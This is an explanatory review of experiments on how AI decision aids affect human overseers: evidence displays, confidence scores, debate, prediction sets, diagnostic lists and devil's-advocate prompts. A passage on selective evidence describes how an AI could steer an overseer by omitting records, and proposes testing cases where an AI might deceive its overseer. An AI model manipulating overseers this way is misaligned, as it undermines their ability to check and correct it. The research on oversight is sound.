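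The assistant was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while unaided people averaged 75.1%, so asking people to check everything would have introduced more errors than it removed. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided people. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the assistant's verdict for the rest raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

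They then asked what help to give people on those 280 sentences. The results below apply only to cases where the AI was unsure.

### Ten versions of the display

Jain and colleagues divided the raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people. One group worked unaided. Another saw the assistant's search queries and results, and a third saw these plus the selected quotes, which the researchers call evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a debate, in which one full output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. All the assisted groups received several warnings that the information could mislead them.

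| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

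(The figure of 45% is the one implied by the other two in its row.)

Showing raters evidence without the AI's verdict helped them when the verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing the full explanation with the verdict helped more when the AI was right but caused severe over-reliance. A verdict with a confidence score and no evidence also caused over-reliance. When raters saw only the verdict, their accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong was lower than without help, but the difference was not statistically clear.

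In signal detection terms, d' measures how well raters tell the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones, and c measures their reluctance to contradict it. Unaided raters had a d' of about 0.85 and a c of 0.14. Evidence raised d' to about 1.18 and c to 0.23. With the reasoning and verdict added, d' was only about 0.95, while c rose to 0.60. So evidence mainly made raters better at judging the AI's verdicts, while the fuller display mainly made them reluctant to contradict it. These figures are approximate, partly because the study counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

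The overall gain from evidence is less certain than the table suggests. Its p-value is 0.023, which is weak when nine displays are each compared with the unaided group. Evidence did significantly better than two other displays, the debate and the verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the rest.

The search results alone did not help, although they contained the quotes that the assistant selected. Raters who saw only the search results also took longer than any other group. The assistant therefore seems to have helped by selecting quotes, which is also how it could most easily mislead people.

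Jain and colleagues point out a limit to the finding that evidence did no harm. They sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, but an AI can find good quotes and still reach the wrong verdict. In those cases, hiding the verdict removes the only faulty part. The study does not show what happens when the quotes themselves are misleading.

### When the raters had practice

The researchers next collected more ratings with the evidence display so they could take a majority vote on each sentence. Combining these votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave an accuracy of 91.3% on the full set, compared with 89.3% using unaided votes. But the researchers had opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

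A later round suggests that it did. Raters from the same pool, now more experienced, got 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences right without help, slightly better than the earlier group had done with evidence. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. Combining the raters' majority votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.5% accuracy with evidence and 90.3% without. The fullest display, which showed evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

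Raters may have learned to find good sources themselves, which would make the assistant's selection redundant. The better raters may also have been more likely to keep taking part. Either way, a display that helps new overseers could be useless or harmful a few months later, so an organisation would have to keep testing it on the people who use it.

Paying raters for accuracy had less effect than practice. In a separate set of groups, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Among unaided raters, those offered the bonus did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but overall accuracy did not clearly improve in any group. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them when offered the bonus.

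All the forms of help slowed raters down. Evidence was among the slower displays, perhaps because raters followed the links to the original pages. This time is spent on checking, but an organisation still has to pay for it.

### Whether people read the evidence

Evidence only helps overseers who look at it, and in earlier experiments between 10% and 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess, each with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty and two documents that were hidden until clicked but opened on the same page. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

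Explanations reduced how much participants read. Without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. This may be because the documents were easy to consult. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, a one-sided explanation did cause harm, but participants who saw it had no article to check.

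The answer options also affected what people focused on. In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked whether each claim was true or false, and people tended to read the documents and ignore the AI. The researchers wanted to study reliance on the AI, so they changed the options to "use AI prediction" or "do more research", and people then focused more on the AI. An organisation that wants overseers to reach their own conclusions could ask them about the case instead of the AI's answer.

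### Evidence for and against each option

Some researchers want the AI to help people test their own ideas as well as select documents. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares two friends who give advice. Bluster tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most decision aids resemble Bluster. Miller proposes building ones that resemble Prudence, which he calls evaluative AI.

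His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three likely diagnoses out of seven possible ones, without ranking them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can do the same for melanoma. An ordinary explanation would give only the reasons for the tool's preferred diagnosis and against the others.

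The case for this design rests partly on how good decision-makers work. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who did best settled on an idea quickly and then looked for evidence against it.

Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where people have time to explore, so it would not suit a programmer who answers hundreds of permission requests. He also acknowledges that people who ignore an AI's explanations might ignore its evidence too, and that the approach will probably take more effort. When he described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. That is weak support for the approach, because people don't always like what helps them. In an experiment Miller cites,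 participants least liked the designs that most reduced over-reliance.

### Two tests with different results

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with a measure called weight of evidence. For an option h and a fact x,

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

The fact supports the option if the weight is positive and counts against it if negative. Suppose the caseworker is considering whether the payroll entry belongs to the claimant. The dates of birth differ in 2% of cases where it does, because of typing errors, and in 98% of cases where it doesn't. The weight of a mismatch is then log(0.02/0.98), or about −3.9 using natural logarithms, which is strong evidence that the entry isn't the claimant's. The matching name has a weight of zero because the system only flags entries with a matching name, whether or not they are the claimant's.

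In the experiment, 302 people judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence behind it. A second group saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price categories, with no recommendation.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right | Brier score |
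|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 |
| Evidence for the hidden recommendation | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.295 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 |

The Brier score measures how close people's stated probabilities are to the truth, and lower is better. Someone who gives an 80% probability to something that turns out to be true scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, while someone who gives 80% to something false scores 0.64. People scored significantly better with evidence on all three prices than with either of the other two displays, and they took no longer.

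This advantage depends on how often the AI is wrong, which was half the time in the experiment. Compared with a recommendation, evidence on all three prices made people about 21 percentage points less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but about 7 points less likely to agree when it was right. At those rates, people would give more correct answers with the recommendation if the AI were right more than about 76% of the time. The experiment also had no unaided group, so it is unclear how many of the errors the AI caused.

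*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) included an unaided group and found no benefit. The 375 participants each saw 20 facts about four individuals and estimated the probability that each individual earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The AI's Brier score was 0.178, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

| What people saw | Brier score | Average time per decision |
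|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41.3 s |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41.2 s |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56.4 s |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 s |
| Evidence for and against, on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 51.7 s |

Evaluative AI had the worst score, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.154). Participants using it took significantly longer than those given no help or only a recommendation. Participants did not report more mental effort with any of the displays, but they made only four decisions, so effort had little time to build up.

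In the evaluative AI group, 63% of participants opened the evidence in every round, but some participants hardly used it. When explaining their decisions, participants in this group mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the individuals, compared with 3.1 in the unaided group. They may have relied on the AI for some of their thinking even though it never gave them an answer.

The results may have been less encouraging than Google DeepMind's because of what the researchers counted as evidence. The fact-checking assistant gave raters quotes they would otherwise have had to find themselves. In the house and income experiments, every fact was already on the screen, and the AI showed only how much weight it gave each one. According to Fok and Weld, similar explanations seldom let people verify an answer. The weights can also give away the AI's recommendation. If the three prices are equally likely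 to begin with, people can work it out by adding up the weights for each price.

That does not explain why the house experiment succeeded and the income experiment failed. The house experiment compared its displays only with other forms of AI help, and its AI was wrong more often. Kornowicz also hid the evidence until people asked for it. Both experiments tested non-experts, although Miller designed the approach for experts.

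### Equal accuracy with different errors

Two displays can lead to the same accuracy but different mistakes. In Benk and Miller's experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme connected some of the words in a set of 16, which included misleading words. One group had no AI. Another received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and a third also saw explanations. A fourth received recommendations and tools for exploring other interpretations, and a fifth had evidence to explore but no recommendation.

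The five groups were about equally accurate, but c, the amount of evidence people needed before accepting a theme, was lower in all three groups that received recommendations. Compared with the unaided group, c was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.21 lower with a recommendation and exploration tools, and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and explanations. The tools did not cancel out the recommendation's influence. With the tools alone, c was only 0.09 lower, a difference that chance could explain. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but they needed no more or less evidence before accepting a theme.

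Because a hit here is a correctly accepted theme, a lower c means people missed fewer real themes and accepted more false ones. That could be an improvement, because the unaided group was reluctant to accept themes. But if the question were whether a suspect matches the evidence, the same change would lead to more false accusations. The evidence display's advantage is that it seems to leave the threshold where people would have set it themselves.

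The result needs confirmation. A rough calculation suggests that the difference between falls of 0.19 and 0.09 could be due to chance. Miller, who proposed evaluative AI, also worked on both of the more favourable tests of it, while Kornowicz had no part in developing it.

Exploring the evidence was the slowest way to decide, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds with a recommendation alone. An overseer making 100 such decisions a day would spend about 81 minutes on them instead of 48.

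### Selecting evidence can steer the overseer

An AI that selects the evidence can influence the decision without giving a verdict. If it shows the caseworker the payroll entry and the employer's letter but leaves out the page with the claimant's date of birth, the caseworker reaches the wrong conclusion even though everything on the screen is true. A verdict at least shows the caseworker what the AI has concluded, whereas with evidence alone, the caseworker may believe the conclusion is entirely their own.

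The same concern applies to other tools that choose what people read. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a paper on financial analysis, treats selective omission as a form of bias in itself. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) reviews research on web search and concludes that search engines do not present information neutrally. Prominent results can change people's attitudes, often without their noticing, especially if they had no strong opinion before.

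Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, measured such an effect in 2,004 people who saw mock search pages about debated health issues. An AI summary that stressed only the benefits or only the harms moved attitudes in its direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes slightly more than those in the middle. However, these summaries argued for a view. The questions also had no agreed answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone made a mistake.

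A better test requires questions with known answers and a selection of evidence that the researchers have deliberately skewed. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) ran such a test, without AI, in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*. They asked 60 people whether each of ten medical treatments helped, did not help or had inconclusive evidence. Systematic reviews had established the right answers. For eight of the treatments, participants could consult a page of ten search results, of which either eight or two were correct.

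| Search results | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| 8 of 10 correct | 65% |
| 8 of 10 incorrect | 23% |

Incorrect results lowered participants' accuracy almost as much as correct results raised it. When most results were incorrect, participants did worse than random guessing among the three answers, even though the page always included two correct results. People who said they knew more about a treatment were somewhat less affected.

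This is very different from the Google DeepMind study, where evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The fact-checking assistant was trained to look for material on both sides, and even its wrong verdicts may have come with sound quotes. Pogacar and colleagues made the selection of evidence itself wrong. Showing only evidence may therefore protect overseers when an AI reasons badly about the evidence, but not when it ​selects the evidence badly.

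The distortion can be unintentional. In one case in the house experiment, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price when the correct answer was high. Le and colleagues report that all the participants who saw evidence on every price chose medium.

Neither Pogacar and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues compared the same skewed selection of evidence with and without a verdict. An experiment on AI oversight could give some people balanced quotes and others genuine quotes chosen to support a false conclusion, and show half of each group the AI's verdict as well. If people who saw skewed quotes made fewer errors without the verdict, hiding it would still offer some protection. If they made just as many errors without it and were more confident in their wrong answers, showing only the evidence could be more dangerous when an AI might be trying to deceive its overseer. The experiment should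 also record how often people looked for information the AI had not shown them.

Showing where the evidence comes from might help. Warren and colleagues deliberately left out the names of their sources, and participants tried to guess how reliable each document was from its style. Some trusted documents more because they contained statistics, which a misleading document can easily include.

Google DeepMind's evidence display also let raters open the full search results, so they could see which quotes the assistant had left out. This would expose a biased choice among the results, but not biased search queries. For routine decisions, an organisation can avoid relying on the AI's selection by deciding in advance which records always appear. The welfare office could require every proposal to stop payments to show both dates of birth.

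## Ranked lists and shortlists

An AI system can also offer the overseer several possible answers. In the welfare office, suppose the AI gives a 42% probability that the right decision is to stop the payments, 35% that it is to ask for documents, 15% that it is to continue the payments and 8% that it is to reduce them. A ranked list shows all four options in that order. A fixed-length shortlist shows the top two options for every claim, however obvious or doubtful. A prediction set varies in length, with one option when the AI is confident and several when it is not.

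A full ranked list includes all four answers, but its order can anchor the caseworker on the first. A fixed-length shortlist can omit the right answer, and the caseworker can't tell from its length when that is likely. A prediction set can also omit the right answer, but its length gives some indication of when that is likely, and its designer can choose roughly how often it happens.

### How to build a prediction set

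The usual method is conformal prediction, which works with any model that can score the possible answers. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version, which uses past cases with known answers to set a cut-off. The AI must not have trained on these cases. With nine past claims and a target of 80%, the office would proceed as follows.

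1. For each past claim, take the probability the AI gave to the right answer and subtract it from 1. The score is high if the AI thought the right answer unlikely.
2. Sort the scores. Suppose they are 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.15, 0.24, 0.36, 0.49, 0.70 and 0.88.
3. Find the cut-off. With n past cases and an allowed error rate of α, it is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70.
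4. For a new claim, include every option that scores 0.70 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 30%.

| Option | Easy claim | Hard claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stop payments | 1% | 42%, included |
| Ask for documents | 4% | 35%, included |
| Reduce payments | 2% | 8% |
| Continue payments | 93%, included | 15% |

If the office wanted 90% coverage instead, the cut-off would be the ninth score, 0.88, and any option with a probability of at least 12% would qualify. The set for the hard claim would also include continuing the payments, while the set for the easy claim would stay the same.

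If the new claim comes from the same mix as the nine old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when all ten scores are sorted. It therefore lands in the first eight positions 80% of the time, and the set then contains the right answer. Unlike the confidence display discussed earlier, the method works even if the AI's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor model usually produces longer sets.

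### What the guarantee means for one case

The 80% is an average over many claims and over the collections of past claims the office might have used to set the cut-off. It is not the probability that the caseworker's screen shows the right answer for the current claim. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes mistakenly describe these sets as a personalised measure of uncertainty. No method can guarantee coverage for individual cases without further assumptions about the data.

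Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 96% of 800 routine claims but only 66% of 200 claims where two people share a name. Overall coverage is 90%, but a caseworker who handles only the shared-name claims would find the right answer missing about a third of the time. The office could set a separate cut-off for these claims, but it would need enough past examples of them.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) examines this problem with simulated decision-makers. One always recognises the right answer when it is in the set, so its accuracy on any category equals the coverage for that category. If sets included a rare disease for only 40% of the patients who had it, even a perfect diagnostician restricted to those sets would miss the other 60%. In tests on photographs of species, a different way of scoring the options raised accuracy for the worst-served categories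 and lowered it only slightly for the best-served ones.

The guarantee also lapses if new cases stop resembling the old ones, for instance because the benefit rules have changed. And it doesn't ensure that the other options in the set are plausible. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the categories several experts had chosen for each image. The sets reliably contained the right category but often included unlikely ones too. An overseer could waste time on these or choose one by mistake.

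### Variable and fixed lengths compared

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether varying the length of a list helps people. The researchers gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: naming an object after seeing a photograph of it for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the AI's top three answers, and 50 saw a prediction set, whose length varied. The researchers told people how often the lists contained the right answer, but hid the AI's ranking and probabilities. People with a list could choose an answer outside it, and everyone saw the correct answer after each decision.

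| Task | Average length of prediction set | Set contained right answer | Top three contained right answer | AI's first choice was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 94.1% | 95.0% | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 91.8% | 94.4% | 67.2% |
| Names | 1.82 | 98.2% | 98.3% | 91.1% |

People were significantly more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed lists on all three tasks (one-sided p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008), although the sets were slightly less likely to contain the right answer. On the emotions task, for example, accuracy was 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with a fixed list of the top three. Prediction sets clearly saved time only on the names task.

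The sets were shorter on average and more informative about uncertainty, and the experiment can't fully separate the two advantages. In a follow-up on the emotions task, Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the average set from 2.49 to 2.77 options at the same target coverage, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did best on sets with a single option, and the longer version had fewer of these.

A set with one option is effectively a single recommendation, so some of the benefit may come from people agreeing with an AI that is usually right when it is confident. People did tend to do worse with prediction sets than without help on the kinds of object that the AI recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries. Overseers can use long sets as a sign to slow down, since unaided people also made more mistakes on the examples that had longer sets.

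Cresswell and colleagues found it encouraging that people chose an answer from the prediction set about as often as the set contained the right one. On the objects task, for instance, people chose from the set 95% of the time, and the stated rate at which it contained the right answer was 94%. But, like an approval rate, this figure doesn't show whether the sets people rejected were the ones that lacked the right answer.

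### Taking away the option to disagree

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people should be able to answer outside the set at all. They had 2,751 people sort 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. In the strict version, people could choose only from the prediction set. In the lenient version, they could also choose "Other" and then pick any category. (If no option met the cut-off and the set was empty, people in both versions could choose freely.)

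People did better with the strict version at every cut-off that gave competitive results. Being able to leave the set helps when the right answer is missing, but it also lets people abandon a right answer that is there. The lenient version gives higher accuracy only if

(1 − coverage) × rescue rate > coverage × abandonment rate.

The rescue rate is how often people find the right answer when the set lacks it. The abandonment rate is how often they leave a set from which they would otherwise have chosen correctly. Suppose coverage is 90%, so the set lacks the right answer in 100 of 1,000 cases, and people rescue 30 of those. They lose all of that benefit if they abandon the right answer in 30 of the other 900 cases, or only one in 30.

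Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez report that, in the lenient version, people found the right answer outside the set in fewer cases than they answered wrongly when the set contained it. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because the wrong answers include cases where people picked a wrong option from the set, a mistake they could also have made in the strict version.

Strict choice also works partly by automating decisions, since a set with one option leaves the person nothing to decide. Automation was likely to raise accuracy in this experiment because the AI's first choice was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for unaided people. It could lower accuracy if the overseer were better than the AI or had information that the AI lacked. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who talks to a patient and learns something that is not in the patient's record.

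Restricting overseers to the set therefore raises average accuracy but prevents them from overruling the AI when the right answer is missing, which is when they most need to. Suppose the set for the mistaken payroll match contains only stopping and reducing the payments. A caseworker who has noticed the two different dates of birth knows that both options are wrong but still has to choose one. The restriction would also be hard to reconcile with the EU rule that overseers of high-risk systems must be able to disregard or override the output, unless the display offered an alternative, such as referring the claim to a colleague. And if nobody can answer outside the set, the office cannot learn from its caseworkers' decisions that the right option is repeatedly missing.

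The comparison covered a single task, and the participants were not specialists. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the approach from naming things to taking a series of actions. In the study, 1,600 people played a game about controlling wildfires. An AI agent narrowed down the possible actions, with an algorithm learning how much to narrow them, and players had to choose from those that remained. The study comes partly from the same researchers and tests a new application, so it does not independently replicate the result for strict and lenient choice.

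### Limiting the harm from missing answers

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, look for a way to limit the harm that strict choice can cause. By their definition, a system causes counterfactual harm when someone who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong using it.

Nobody can observe the same person deciding the same case both ways for the first time, so measuring this harm requires an assumption. Straitouri and colleagues assume that removing wrong options from a list never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one. If that is true, a strict prediction set does harm only when the right answer is missing and the person would have found it unaided:

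harm rate = P(right when unaided, and right answer not in the set).

An office can estimate the harm rate from its caseworkers' unaided decisions on past claims, before it uses the system on any new claims. Suppose the right answer is missing from the set in 100 of 1,000 claims, and unaided caseworkers would have got 40 of those right. The harm rate is then 40 in 1,000, or 4%. If the sets also prevent 120 mistakes on other claims, accuracy rises by eight percentage points, but 40 claimants receive a wrong decision they would not have received without the AI.

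To cap the harm, the office tries different cut-offs on n past claims and counts the number of harmed claims, k, at each one. It then uses the shortest sets for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the cap.

With 199 past claims, it can accept at most nine harmed claims under a 5% cap and only one under a 1% cap. Like coverage, the cap applies to the average over many claims, so the harm could still fall mainly on one group of claimants.

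Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on distorted photographs like those in the earlier study. Any cut-off that narrowed people's choices caused some harm, and a 1% cap on harm ruled out the cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy.

The assumption behind the calculation is plausible but impossible to test directly. A weaker, testable version is that people do at least as well on average when a list containing the right answer gets shorter. The experiment with 2,751 people supported this version for all but the easiest images. But the weaker version gives only upper and lower limits for the harm, which are often far apart. The method also treats every mistake as equally serious, although wrongly stopping a claimant's payments usually does more harm than unnecessarily asking for a document.

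### Lists of possible diagnoses

Doctors have long used lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) tested a list of ten diagnoses from an AI system. Twenty-two physicians read written histories of 16 real patients and had two minutes to write down up to three diagnoses for each. Half of the physicians also saw the AI's list. The researchers chose the patients so that the list contained the right diagnosis for eight of them but not for the other eight.

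| Patients | Physicians who saw the list | Physicians who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the list | 84.1% correct | 72.7% correct |
| Right diagnosis missing | 30.7% correct | 38.6% correct |
| All 16 | 57.4% correct | 56.3% correct |

(The two subtotals for physicians without the list add up to one fewer correct answer than the published total.)

The list seems to have improved accuracy when it contained the right diagnosis and reduced it when it did not, with almost no difference overall. None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that the list would improve overall accuracy if it contained the right diagnosis for at least a little over 40% of patients. The overall result therefore reflects the researchers' decision to make the list wrong half the time, and a more accurate AI could well produce a benefit.

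In 14.8% of answers from physicians with the list, every diagnosis was wrong and appeared on the list. The rate was 25.0% for interns and 9.4% for fully trained physicians. Harada and colleagues count these answers as errors of commission, but physicians could have reached some of the same wrong diagnoses without the list.

A second analysis of the trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), gives an idea of how often that happens. Of the diagnoses from physicians who saw the list, 70.2% were on it, compared with 55.1% of those from physicians who did not see it. The list thus seems to have changed about 15% of the diagnoses. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, 56% of the diagnoses from physicians who saw it were still on the list.

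Most of the residents and fully trained physicians reported thinking of their own diagnoses first and then checking the list, whereas most interns looked at the list soon after reading the case. Hullman and colleagues similarly describe some people using a prediction set to verify an answer they already have and others using it to limit the answers they consider. A diagnosis missing from the list is more dangerous for the second group, because they may never think of it.

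Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested a fixed checklist without AI. They asked 90 medical students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students received an alphabetical list of 17 possible causes, which contained the right diagnosis for three of the patients. The researchers warned these students that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

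| What students had | Correct final diagnosis | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Instructions to write their own list | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Checklist with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| Checklist without it | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

The checklist improved students' accuracy only when it contained the right diagnosis. When it didn't, accuracy fell from 49% to 43%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Students' confidence rose significantly in both cases, so those with an incomplete checklist became more confident without becoming more accurate.

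The incomplete checklist did not seem to stop students from thinking of other diagnoses. They listed the right diagnosis as a possibility in 66% of cases, compared with 69% for students who had to make their own list. When the checklist included the right diagnosis, the figure was 89%. The checklist therefore seems to have helped mainly by reminding students of diagnoses they would have overlooked. But students sometimes considered the right diagnosis and still gave the wrong final answer, which a longer checklist cannot fix.

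### A live diagnostic assistant

Newer systems update their list while the doctor is talking to the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested one with 13 family physicians in Spain. Each physician held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the system listened and displayed possible diagnoses with short reasons, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider.

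| Adjusted results | Without the assistant | With the assistant | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis among the physician's top three | 62.3% | 74.6% | 0.01 |
| Right diagnosis first | 47.8% | 57.0% | 0.08 |
| Physician's first diagnosis matched the AI's when the AI was wrong | 38.8% | 55.8% | 0.09 |

The assistant made physicians more likely to include the right diagnosis among their top three. This is useful early in a patient's care, because the physician can order tests to choose between the possibilities. The evidence that it helped them rank the right diagnosis first is weaker, and an overseer who has to approve one action needs to be able to pick out the best option.

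The last row is a better measure of over-reliance than the count of commission errors in the earlier trial. The assistant also ran in the background of the unaided consultations, so Cusacovich and colleagues could see how often physicians independently reached the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. Unaided physicians did so in about two cases out of five. Seeing the AI's wrong suggestions raised this rate by an estimated 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to +37). The study was too small to show whether the assistant caused over-reliance or to rule out a large effect.

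Assistance appeared to raise accuracy by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and lower it by 8 points in the easiest quarter. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers defined hard cases as those that unaided physicians got wrong more often. If those physicians were merely unlucky on a case, it would count as hard, and the assisted group would appear to do especially well on it.

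The physicians could not use any other reference material, so the experiment doesn't show whether the assistant is better than the resources they normally have. It also can't separate the effects of the list and the suggested questions. The paper lists Medsys AI, the assistant's manufacturer, among its authors' affiliations. The researchers ran the consultations in spring 2025 with an assistant based on GPT-4o, and much stronger models have since been released. A current assistant would probably make fewer mistakes, but physicians might then be less prepared for the ones that remain.

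### The pull of the first item

These experiments provide very little evidence about how strongly people favour the first item on an AI's list. Cresswell and colleagues hid the AI's order, and Kämmer and colleagues used an alphabetical list. Harada and colleagues found that the AI's list influenced physicians' first diagnosis less than their second and third. The share of diagnoses that matched the list rose by 10, 18 and 19 percentage points respectively. But these ranks refer to the physicians' own answers, so the results don't show whether physicians favoured the diagnosis at the top of the AI's list. The results do suggest that physicians used the list more to find alternatives than to replace their leading diagnosis.

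Zhang and colleagues' study of diverted pilots gives slightly more direct evidence on the effect of order, because most of those who saw only recommendations chose the first airport on the list. But that airport was also the usual alternative, and no pilot saw it lower on the list, so its position may not explain their choice. A direct test would give everyone the same options and vary only the order, with the AI's wrong answer first for some people and third for others.

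Hiding the order would prevent people from favouring the first item, but it would also withhold useful information. On the emotions task in Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the prediction sets in no particular order were right 59.1% of the time, whereas always picking the AI's first choice would have been right 67.2% of the time. But on the objects task, people did better on average than the AI's first choice, even without knowing which answer that was.

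## Devil's-advocate displays

A devil's-advocate display presents arguments against the AI's recommendation or the overseer's own choice, whereas a list presents alternatives without arguments for any of them. For example, the display might show that the claimant's supposed employer is 300 miles away.

### Role-played and sincere dissent

The technique comes from committees, where one member argues against the favoured plan whether or not they believe the objection. The management researcher Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on it in 1990 and, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe a similar advantage over methods in which a group relies on an expert whose advice nobody challenges. An overseer with a single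 AI recommendation is in much the same position as that group.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether it matters if an objector believes their own objection. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the experiment. Participants discussed a compensation case with people whose arguments the researchers had in fact written in advance. Each participant favoured a low payment and learned that two others agreed. In some groups another person argued for a high payment, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate, with identical arguments in both cases.

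The role-played objection mainly led participants to think of more support for the view they already held. A later experiment measured the number and quality of people's solutions. Sincere dissent did better than three kinds of role-play, including one in which everyone knew the advocate really held the assigned view. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that you can't argue with someone who is pretending.

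Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings are compatible because Schwenk compared devil's advocates with no advocate, while Nemeth compared them with real dissenters. Like a human devil's advocate, a language model instructed to attack every recommendation is playing a role, and the overseer usually knows it. The closest AI equivalent of a real dissenter would be a second model that examined the case and reached a different answer.

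### Considering the opposite

The usual explanation of why objections help is that people seldom look for evidence against an answer they already have in mind. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested whether getting people to consider the opposite would reduce this bias. They ran two experiments, one on how people interpret new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than being told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The researchers prompted it partly through instructions and partly through materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, which are similar to a devil's-advocate display.

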